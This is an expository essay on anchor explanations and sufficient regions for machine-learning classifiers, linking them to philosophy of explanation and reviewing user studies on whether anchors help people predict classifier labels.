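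A developer who wants to know what a network responds to can learn from unrealistic inputs such as the legless beagles, even if no one ever submits such a picture.

Whether exceptions are worth accepting also depends on the length of the exact explanation. For the Lending Club loans, exact explanations were hardly longer than anchors, so there is little reason to accept exceptions. For German credit, anchors had about two conditions and allowed exceptions, while explanations without exceptions needed nine features. Neither of the 2019 papers reports how many of the counterexamples resemble real applicants, which a bank would most need to know before choosing the shorter rule.

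## Whether a sufficient region gives a reason

Suppose the bank has proved that its classifier approves everyone with an income of at least 6 and a debt of at most 4. The loan applicant, with an income of 7 and a debt of 2, can then be certain of approval, but may still not know why the classifier approved the application. Philosophers of science argued about a very similar problem decades before anyone proposed anchors.

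### Idle conditions

In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that we explain an event by deriving it from laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they required the event to follow logically from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the derivation needs. For example, a crystal turned a flame yellow because it was a sodium salt, and all sodium salts turn flames yellow.

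Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replied with derivations that meet these requirements but explain nothing. John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills, and no man who regularly takes such pills becomes pregnant. It follows that Jones will not become pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. In a similar example, which Salmon credits to Henry Kyburg, someone casts a dissolving spell on a sample of table salt. All table salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so the sample does too. Salmon later wrote that irrelevancies, though harmless in arguments, are "fatal in explanations".

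An anchor can fail in the same way, though Salmon was not writing about classifiers and Ribeiro and colleagues do not cite him. Suppose the bank adds to its rule that the applicant must apply on a weekday. If the classifier ignores the day, the rule still guarantees approval, but the weekday condition is as irrelevant to the result as the pills are in Salmon's example.

A subset-minimal rule can't include the weekday, because the guarantee holds without it, but a search for high precision may include it. Preferring greater coverage would remove the weekday if the search compared every rule, but the search of Ribeiro and colleagues compares only some. Suppose the search has reached "income at least 5 and debt at most 5", with 92% precision. Raising the income limit to 7 would increase precision to 100%, while adding the weekday would leave it at 92%. This gap of 8 percentage points is within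 the search's tolerance of 10, so the search may add the weekday and keep it, although the beam makes this less likely. Lopardo and colleagues found that the official program's anchors sometimes include words the classifier ignores.

Ribeiro and colleagues may well be right that their classifier of released prisoners is unfair, but the presence of race and sex in its anchors doesn't prove that the classifier uses them, because either condition could be idle. A simple check is to remove the condition and see whether precision falls.

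### The broadest uniform class

Salmon's remedy resembles the preference for coverage. He would place an event in the broadest homogeneous class, meaning one within which no further property changes the probability of the outcome. Men are homogeneous with respect to pregnancy, so the class of men who take the pills is needlessly narrow.

A strictly sufficient region is homogeneous because every member has the same label. The region defined by the 95% rule, "income at least 5.25 and debt at most 4.75", is not homogeneous, because the classifier refuses 24% of the people in it whose debt is above 4. By Salmon's standard, the bank should divide this group instead of quoting a 5% risk of refusal to everyone in it.

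Salmon doesn't let the outcome itself define a class, just as Dasgupta and colleagues forbid descriptions that mention the label. His standard would favour the formula over every box for the loan classifier, but for a complicated classifier it would lead back to a description nobody could read.

### Features that the classifier never reads

Requiring an explanation to be minimal removes conditions on features the classifier ignores only if the features can vary independently. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* gives an abstract example that can be applied to a bank. Suppose a classifier approves everyone who has never defaulted on a loan, and the bank also records whether the applicant has ever had a loan. Nobody can default without having had a loan. The approval of an applicant who has never borrowed therefore has two minimal explanations, "no default" and "no previous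 loan". Each guarantees approval for every possible applicant who meets it, although the classifier ignores previous loans.

The paper solves this by preferring regions with greater coverage. "No default" covers everyone without a previous loan, as well as those who repaid one, so the method chooses it over "no previous loan".

Such dependencies can create a huge number of superfluous explanations. In another of the paper's examples, taken here with 21 yes-or-no features, the classifier uses only the last feature, which is "yes" exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are. If every feature is "yes", any ten of those 20 form a minimal explanation. Preferring greater coverage eliminates all 184,756 of these explanations and leaves only the feature that the classifier uses.

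Coverage can't show which of two features a classifier uses if the features always agree. If the bank copied each default into a second register, "no default" and "no entry in the register" would cover exactly the same people. To find out which the classifier uses, somebody would have to submit an invented application in which the two disagree, even though such impossible inputs are a nuisance when predicting real decisions.

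### Several anchors for one decision

Even without idle conditions, one decision can have several anchors. Consider an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 9, whom the loan classifier refuses. Three perfect anchors are:

| Anchor for refusal | Conditions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Income below 2 | 1 | 20% |
| Debt above 8 | 1 | 20% |
| Income below 6 and debt above 4 | 2 | 36% |

The income and debt rules tie for shortest, so preferring short rules doesn't settle which to choose. The third rule has the most coverage because it is the largest sufficient box, but it is also the longest rule. Short anchors usually have high coverage, but here preferring short rules conflicts with preferring coverage.

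The choice matters because the applicant, if told only "debt above 8", might conclude that paying off the debt would be enough, when the classifier also refuses everyone with an income below 2. Each short anchor is a correct explanation, but either one is misleading without the other.

Watson and colleagues therefore return a ranked list of minimal sufficient conditions, whereas the anchor program returns only one. Their method, LENS, examines every subset of features, so it is feasible only with a moderate number of them. To explain a spam classifier, they had to reduce each email to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line. The list can also grow too long to read, as with the 30 explanations for one member of Congress.

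### Anchors that disagree

Ribeiro and colleagues consider it unlikely that two anchors for different labels will apply to the same input, partly because anchors have high precision. Their procedure for choosing a small set of anchors to show a user also favours sets with little overlap. If a conflict did arise, they would alert the user, suggest further investigation and perhaps raise the precision threshold.

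High precision limits how much two anchors for different labels can overlap. For each input in the overlap, at least one anchor is wrong, so the overlap can't exceed the total of their exceptions. If both have at least 95% precision, the overlap is at most 5% of the sum of their coverages.

For the loan classifier, the rule "income at most 7.1 and debt at least 2.9" predicts refusal with a precision of 95.2% and covers 50.4% of applicants. Its box overlaps the box of the 95% rule for approval in a square of side 1.85. This square contains 3.4% of all applicants, which is close to the limit of about 3.65%. Among applicants who meet the approval rule, 15% also meet the refusal rule.

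The overlap is large because both rules gain coverage by extending across the same decision boundary. Choosing anchors with little overlap would help someone studying the whole classifier, but not two neighbours comparing their letters from the bank. A higher threshold would shrink the overlap.

### How necessary an anchor is

A sufficient condition may be far from necessary. Watson and colleagues measure both properties as probabilities. For a condition c and a label y,

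sufficiency = P(label is y, given that c holds)

necessity = P(c holds, given that the label is y)

Sufficiency is the precision of an anchor, and necessity is the share of inputs with the label that the condition covers. For approval by the loan classifier, the values are:

| Condition | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Income at least 4 and debt at most 2 | 100% | 37.5% |
| Income at least 6 and debt at most 4 | 100% | 50% |
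| Income at least 5.25 and debt at most 4.75 | 95% | 67% |
| Income at least 2 | 40% | 100% |
| Income minus debt at least 2 | 100% | 100% |

Watson and colleagues say that their measure of necessity adds information "entirely lacking in Anchors", which is slightly overstated for a single rule. If one distribution is used throughout, necessity equals precision times coverage, divided by the overall share of inputs with the label. Among perfect anchors for the same label, greater coverage therefore means greater necessity. The method does add a figure for several conditions together. For example, "income below 2" and "debt above 8" together account for 53% of refusals.

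This kind of necessity still doesn't show what would happen if an applicant failed the condition. Half of approved applicants meet the condition of having an income of at least 6 and a debt of at most 4, but the classifier refuses 81% of applicants who fail it. "Every approved applicant meets the condition" and "everyone who fails the condition is refused" are logically equivalent, but Watson and colleagues point out that the corresponding probabilities can differ.

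### What would have changed the label

An applicant who asks why a bank refused a loan usually wants to know why the bank didn't approve it. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) distinguish abductive explanations, which answer "why?", from contrastive explanations, which answer "why not?" with minimal sets of features that could change the label.

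As in the mortgage example, one can work out either kind of explanation from the other, because fixing some features guarantees the label exactly when no change to the other features can alter it. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* shows that this connection still holds when each feature can take any value from a set.

For the refused applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 9, either value alone guarantees refusal. The applicant can't get approval by changing only one, so a contrastive explanation must include both features. For the approved applicant with an income of 7 and a debt of 2, the only abductive explanation includes both features. The contrastive explanations are income alone and debt alone, since a large enough change in either would lead to refusal.

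An explanation is easy to miss, as an example from Ignatiev and colleagues shows. Their decision tree predicts that a user will read a text if it is short and either the thread is new or the author is known, and will skip it otherwise. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, they give "short and new thread" as the only abductive explanation. But "short and known author" is another, because the user then reads the text whether the thread is new or old. The contrastive explanations show this, since changing the length is enough to change the prediction, but if the length stays the same, both the thread and the author must change.

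Contrastive explanations can also be easier to find. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that an algorithm can find all of them for a decision tree's label in polynomial time, which is not true of abductive explanations.

A single anchor provides part of the contrast. If "income below 2" guarantees refusal, an income of at least 2 is necessary for approval. A perfect anchor for refusal therefore shows an applicant what has to change, but not what change would be enough. This inference fails for an anchor with exceptions, because an applicant may be approved while still meeting its conditions.

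A counterfactual explanation gives a change that is sufficient for a different label. For example, the classifier would have approved the refused applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 4. Watson and colleagues describe counterfactuals as another search for sufficiency, this time for the least costly change that produces the other label. Counterfactuals are therefore more useful than anchors to someone who wants a different decision. An approved applicant who wants to know which changes would keep the approval learns more from an anchor.

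Counterfactuals also leave the problem of choosing among explanations. DiCE, a program that generates varied counterfactuals, might tell one person that the prediction would have changed if they were 91 and retired, or 44 and a teacher. Watson and colleagues would combine these into one explanation, "because of your age and occupation", and give the smallest change to those two features. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) concludes that explanations based on sufficiency and on necessity are often incomplete and complement each other.

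### An anchor with nine conditions

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which a sufficient condition seems to explain very little. A classifier predicts that a man in the income dataset earns more than $50,000, with a probability of only 0.57. The anchor uses nine of his twelve features: his age group, education, marital status, occupation, role in the household, race, sex, capital losses and country. It leaves out only his type of employer, capital gains and working hours.

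The Anchors paper describes a man for whom almost any change in features changes the prediction. His anchor shows that the conditions for his prediction are very specific, but it applies to few other people and offers little insight beyond the fact that he is near a decision boundary. The paper suggests that LIME's weights may be preferable here, although users may still apply them too widely.

One could call a long anchor a failed explanation, or an accurate report that no simple reason exists. Some evidence supports the second view. Watson and colleagues examined a classifier that labelled the words "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. The anchor contained six of the seven words. They found that replacing almost any word would reverse the label, so the long anchor was a fair sign that the prediction was fragile.

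LENS found that "choose" or "even" alone was sufficient for the negative label, yet changing other words could reverse it. Both findings can hold because LENS tests sufficiency by inserting words from the sentence into a reference text, but tests for reversals by replacing words in the original sentence. A word can be sufficient in the reference text without guaranteeing the label in the original sentence. The same label can therefore have a short explanation in one setting and a long one in another.

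Some of the nine conditions may also be redundant. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract rules from a simplified version of the same dataset, including the rule that every husband is married. Under that rule, "married" adds nothing to "husband". The anchor program may still need both conditions, because without "married" its altered inputs could include a husband who had never married, and the classifier might label him differently. Yu and colleagues find that ruling out such combinations can shorten exact explanations.

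A label can have a simple reason even when its anchor is long and every condition in the anchor is necessary. Suppose a classifier uses twelve yes-or-no features and approves anyone with at least nine "yes" answers. The rule is simple, but an anchor that fixes individual answers must fix nine of them to guarantee approval. If the answers are independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no", fixing eight "yes" answers gives a precision of 93.75%, so even a 95% threshold requires nine.

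An anchor's length also doesn't show whether an applicant is near the boundary. Someone with exactly nine "yes" answers and someone with twelve both need an anchor with nine conditions. The first person has only one such anchor and would lose approval by changing any one of the nine answers. The second has 220 and would have to change four answers to lose approval. The number of anchors and the size of the contrastive explanations do show how secure the decision is.

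A long anchor is therefore best read as showing that the search found no shorter rule in its vocabulary. Weights would describe the twelve-question classifier much better, since every answer counts equally. This supports Ribeiro and colleagues' suggestion that LIME may sometimes be preferable.

### The classifier's behaviour and causes in the world

A defender of anchors could reply that much of this criticism sets too high a standard for them. Ribeiro and colleagues set out to explain a classifier's behaviour to its users. An anchor that mentions marriage implies only that the classifier predicts a high salary for people who meet the rule, not that marriage raises anyone's salary.

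This is a good reply to objections about causes in the world. It also avoids another difficulty for Hempel and Oppenheim's account. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. An anchor always goes from features to label, as the classifier does.

The reply doesn't justify idle conditions, because whether a classifier uses the day of the week is a fact about the classifier. But the defender can test this more easily than a scientist can test whether a pill works, by changing the day, leaving everything else the same and running the classifier again.

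The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes explanation from description, such as an accurate entry in a bird guide. A strictly sufficient region does more than describe past decisions, because it implies that the label would have been the same under any change that kept the applicant inside the region. That is at least part of a reason, since it separates changes that can't affect the decision from changes that might.

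A sufficient region is still not advice about what to do. Watson and colleagues looked for changes that might improve the prediction for a 23-year-old loan applicant. When they treated the features as independent, one option was to reduce the loan's duration from 45 to 30 months. That option disappeared when they let a change in one feature affect others through an assumed causal model. With the loan classifier, too, an applicant might sell a car to pay off a debt and then lose the job that required the car. No one could predict that from a rule about the classifier alone.

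## Whether people predict a classifier better with anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues want anchors to be short so that readers can use them to predict a classifier's labels for new inputs. A rule's precision doesn't show whether people can do this, because they may misread the rule, forget it or apply it too widely. Researchers have therefore tested anchors on people, with mixed results.

### Simulated users

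Ribeiro and colleagues began with simulated readers. They trained three classifiers on each of three datasets, which covered incomes, released prisoners and Lending Club loans. The classifiers were a linear model, an ensemble of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. A simulated reader received the explanation of one record and used it to predict the classifier's labels in a separate test set.

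With an anchor, the reader answered whenever a record met the rule. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, but the reader could answer for only 1.1% to 28.6% of the records.

LIME doesn't indicate how far its feature weights hold, so it is less obvious how to simulate its reader. Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated a naive reader, who applied the weights to every record and was right for 65.7% to 81.0% of them. They also simulated a cautious reader, who answered only when the weights gave a probability above a threshold. They set the threshold so that this reader was as precise as the anchor reader. The cautious reader answered for 1.5% to 21.6% of the records, more than the anchor reader in five of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier and fewer in the other four.

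LIME's weights therefore held about as much usable information as the anchors did. But a reader only has to check an anchor's conditions, while using LIME's weights requires choosing a threshold. The right threshold varied from 67% to 91%, and finding it required the test labels, which a real reader wouldn't have.

A well-chosen set of anchors can cover much more of the data than a single anchor. For the boosted trees trained on the prisoner data, the average anchor covered 4.8% of the test records, while ten anchors chosen for their joint coverage together covered about half.

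A simulated reader never misreads a rule, so these figures describe what a perfect reader could do. Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded in *Nothing Else Matters* that only experiments with people could show how precisely readers would use LIME's weights.

### Twenty-six students

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student looked through ten of a classifier's predictions without explanations, then predicted its labels for ten new cases. The student did the same after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. Every student worked with both the income data and the prisoner data, using anchors for one and LIME for the other. The researchers told the students to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

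The table shows how often people answered, how often those answers were right and how long each prediction took. Multiplying the first two figures gives the approximate share of all cases that people got right, and subtracting this from the share they answered gives the approximate share they got wrong.

| Data and explanations | Answered | Precision | Right, of all cases | Wrong, of all cases | Seconds per prediction |
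|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, none | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 36% | 29.8 |
| Incomes, one from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 28% | 28.5 |
| Incomes, one anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 43% | 0% | 13.0 |
| Incomes, two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% | 8% | 37.8 |
| Incomes, two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% | 8% | 10.5 |
| Prisoners, none | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% | 11% | 35.7 |
| Prisoners, one from LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% | 1% | 24.6 |
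| Prisoners, one anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% | 1% | 14.4 |
| Prisoners, two from LIME | 63.1% | 72.9% | 46% | 17% | 24.4 |
| Prisoners, two anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43% | 2% | 19.2 |

On the income data, students with one anchor were right in 43% of cases, about as often as students with no explanation. They made no mistakes, whereas students with no explanation were wrong in 36% of cases. Students with one LIME explanation were right in 61% of cases and wrong in 28%. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, LIME scores 61 − 28c per hundred cases and anchors score 43, so anchors are better if c is above about 0.6.

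The other comparisons don't all favour anchors. After two explanations of the income classifier, students with LIME and students with anchors were both wrong in about 8% of cases, but those with LIME were right far more often. For the prisoners, students gave more than twice as many right answers after one LIME explanation as after one anchor, and both groups made hardly any mistakes. A second LIME explanation made students much less precise, and students with anchors then did better. Each figure for LIME or anchors comes from only about 13 students and 130 cases, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

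The students also predicted how a program would answer questions about two pictures, choosing among its five most common answers. With anchors, their precision was 93.0% for one picture and 98.9% for the other, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% for LIME. Students with LIME answered about twice as often as students with anchors. For the first picture, they were less precise than students with no explanation, who reached 61.5%.

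Anchors were faster to use in every task, and 21 of the 26 students preferred them. Many said that applying a rule was easier than combining LIME's weights. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that anchors give people higher precision with less effort. That fits most of these results, but it doesn't mean that people with anchors predict more cases correctly.

### When people have to answer

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) objects to parts of this design. Letting people skip questions favours very specific explanations, because people who see them are not penalized for skipping most cases. People could also succeed by guessing the true label instead of the classifier's, since a good classifier is usually right. No group saw the same examples both with and without explanations.

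Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics predicted the labels of two neural networks, one for incomes and one for film reviews, using anchors, LIME or one of three other kinds of explanation. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the network's labels and predicted its labels for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the labels for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the network's label for it, and predicted the label of an altered version before and after seeing an explanation of the original.

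Everyone had to answer every question. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs so that the network mislabeled half of them and gave half of the altered inputs a different label. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The first two rows and the last two divide the same answers in different ways.

| Answers | Accuracy before | Change with anchors | Change with LIME |
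|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 70.7% | +5.0 (±8.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.7 (±9.4) | +1.0 (±9.6) |
| Forward test | 69.7% | +0.9 (±10.5) | +5.7 (±9.1) |
| Counterfactual test | 63.1% | +5.7 (±7.9) | +5.3 (±10.6) |

The only statistically significant change in the table is LIME's improvement on the income data. Anchors may still have helped, since their effect on the income data could be anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 14, a range that includes LIME's estimate. Each estimate depends on only a few people, because the 39 completed tests were spread over ten combinations of method and data.

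Forced answers don't fully explain why the two studies disagree. If the students in the 2018 study had tossed a coin whenever they chose "I don't know" about an income, anchors would still have shown a large gain over no explanation. The students would have been right in about 54% of cases without explanations, 66% with one LIME explanation and 72% with one anchor. After two explanations, the figures would have been 81% for LIME and 73% for anchors.

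Other differences probably matter too. Hase and Bansal's students had to remember 16 explained examples, which some found difficult, whereas the earlier students had seen only one or two explanations. The balancing also made the income network's mistakes about three times as common in the experiment as among ordinary test records, where it was right 83.5% of the time. An anchor's precision among altered copies of one record might not hold in such a sample. Some of the improvement in the 2018 study may also have come from practice, since everyone first predicted without explanations.

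In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, an anchor was correct but didn't help. The network labelled a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the anchor was that single word. The altered review had "teary" instead, along with two other changed words, and the network labelled it negative. The anchor no longer applied, so it didn't indicate the new label. Participants in the 2018 study could answer "I don't know", but these students had to guess. Of the 13 answers they gave after seeing an explanation of any kind, only 7 were right.

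Hase and Bansal's balancing of the inputs can even make a reader more accurate for making a logical mistake. If an anchor is perfect, every altered input that receives a different label must break the rule. If 20% of the altered inputs still meet the rule and 50% receive a different label, a reader who tosses a coin whenever the rule fails will be right 60% of the time, while one who wrongly treats the rule as necessary, and always predicts a different label when it fails, will be right 70% of the time. The second strategy would do worse if most altered inputs kept their label.

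*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) simulated the income task with trained programs in place of people. After 16 training examples, the programs were right 82.3% of the time without explanations, 89.2% with anchors and 94.2% with LIME, the same ranking as for Hase and Bansal's students. However, the programs received an explanation of each input they had to label. Hase and Bansal avoided this in their forward test because such an explanation can give the answer away.

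All of these results concern the models of their time, mostly small networks and tree ensembles. They don't show how well people would predict a current language model with anchors.

### Less familiar classifiers

People have some idea of what makes a film review positive, but much less idea of how a program recognises text written by a language model. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) used a similar forward test to examine whether explanations help people predict the output of three such programs. The 36 participants were computer science students, most of whom had never worked with explanation methods.

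Anchors barely changed people's accuracy, from 69.4% to 69.9%. SHAP's credit scores raised it from 75.5% to 77.8%, but neither change was significant. LIME significantly lowered accuracy, from 74.1% to 64.4%.

Schoenegger and colleagues lowered the required precision from the usual 95% to 75% and limited the number of samples, because the search often failed to finish within an hour. Repeated runs on the same text also gave very different anchors. The experiment therefore shows what users could expect from anchors that were feasible to compute for these detectors, and a more thorough search might find better ones.

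The participants' ratings did not reflect how well each method helped them predict. They rated LIME the most useful and anchors the least, though LIME was the only method that made their predictions significantly worse. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct answers. The strong preference for anchors in the 2018 study is therefore weak evidence that anchors help people predict. *AI Explainability*, a laboratory study that tracked participants' eye movements, compared displays based on anchors and three other methods and found that users "do not necessarily prefer simple explanations".

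### Loan decisions explained to non-experts

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, mostly of people who knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each of the 438 participants saw one of six kinds of display explaining a classifier's loan recommendations in the same seven scenarios. Six scenarios had a single applicant, and the seventh compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex. The classifier used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and it favoured men.

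Anchors had the lowest average comprehension score, 23.0, and LIME had the highest, 41.2, but the questions suited LIME better. Participants had to say whether the classifier would approve the applicant they were shown, which feature had the most predictive power, and which factors pushed towards "yes" or "no". LIME displays the strength and direction of each feature's effect, and an anchor contains neither. Every question concerned an applicant whose decision the display explained, so the study didn't test whether participants could predict new cases.

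Still, people who receive a loan decision may well want to know which features counted against them. Kaufman and colleagues also asked participants about bias. Those with anchors perceived less bias than those with LIME (average scores of 11.9 and 14.2) and trusted the classifier slightly more. The kind of display had a significant overall effect on both measures. An anchor can leave out sex whenever the other conditions are enough to settle the label, even if the classifier uses sex, so a reader may wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores it.

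### What readers add to a rule

Other kinds of short rule have also had modest effects. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) asked healthy volunteers to imagine having diabetes and choosing an insulin dose with a program's advice. Some received rules that contrasted the advice with an alternative, such as a lower dose below 10 degrees and a normal dose above 30. Unlike an anchor, these rules described both sides of the decision.

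The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the program, which included predicting its advice in new situations. But they also seemed to persuade people to follow the advice when it was wrong, and they didn't improve decisions about the dose. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest this is because the explanations gave details of single decisions without the underlying reasons. The 2018 study of anchors tested only whether people could predict a classifier correctly, which is a separate skill from knowing when to disagree with it.

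Readers may also draw conclusions about cases that a rule doesn't cover. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) examined explanations that were easy to understand but left some information unspecified. Participants were fairly confident in their answers about the missing information, whether or not they were right. The study didn't test anchors, but an applicant told that low debt and high income guarantee approval may make a similar mistake and assume that everyone else is refused. The students in the 2018 study had an explicit "I don't know" option to remind them that a rule might not apply, but a letter from a bank usually has no such reminder.

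Language models' explanations of their own answers can fail in the same way as the "bittersweet" anchor. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) analysed people's comments on how they had predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions. An explanation could help if it stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up question, but it was less useful if the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't addressed.

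More anchors cover more cases but are also more likely to conflict. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reproduced the 2018 experiments and generated anchors for all the validation records. For every dataset and classifier, some anchors for different labels overlapped. Ribeiro and colleagues had thought such conflicts unlikely, and their students never saw more than two anchors for the same income or prisoner classifier. Another experiment would be needed to learn how people choose between conflicting rules.

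### Balls and minimal conditions

These experiments tested short rules, not Mullins's balls or the minimal conditions of the logic-based approach, so they provide no direct evidence that people find either kind of region simple.

Researchers who work on minimal conditions do consider readers' limits. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* justifies shorter explanations by citing the known limits on how much information people can process. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) acknowledges the criticism that minimal conditions may become too large to comprehend when there are many variables. These are good reasons to test such explanations on people, but they aren't evidence of how well people can use them.

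Some of the evidence on anchors should also apply to minimal conditions, because a minimal condition with three parts looks the same to a reader as an anchor with three parts. The anchors in the 2018 study had between one and five parts. Exact explanations for the German credit data averaged nine features, well outside that range.

A ball is harder to compare with anything in these studies. To check whether an applicant lies inside one, the reader has to square the differences from the centre and add them up, and the students in 2018 found even combining LIME's weights harder than checking a rule. If the bank instead described a typical applicant and promised to approve everyone similar enough, the reader would have to judge what counts as similar enough, much as a reader of LIME has to guess how far from the observation the weights hold.
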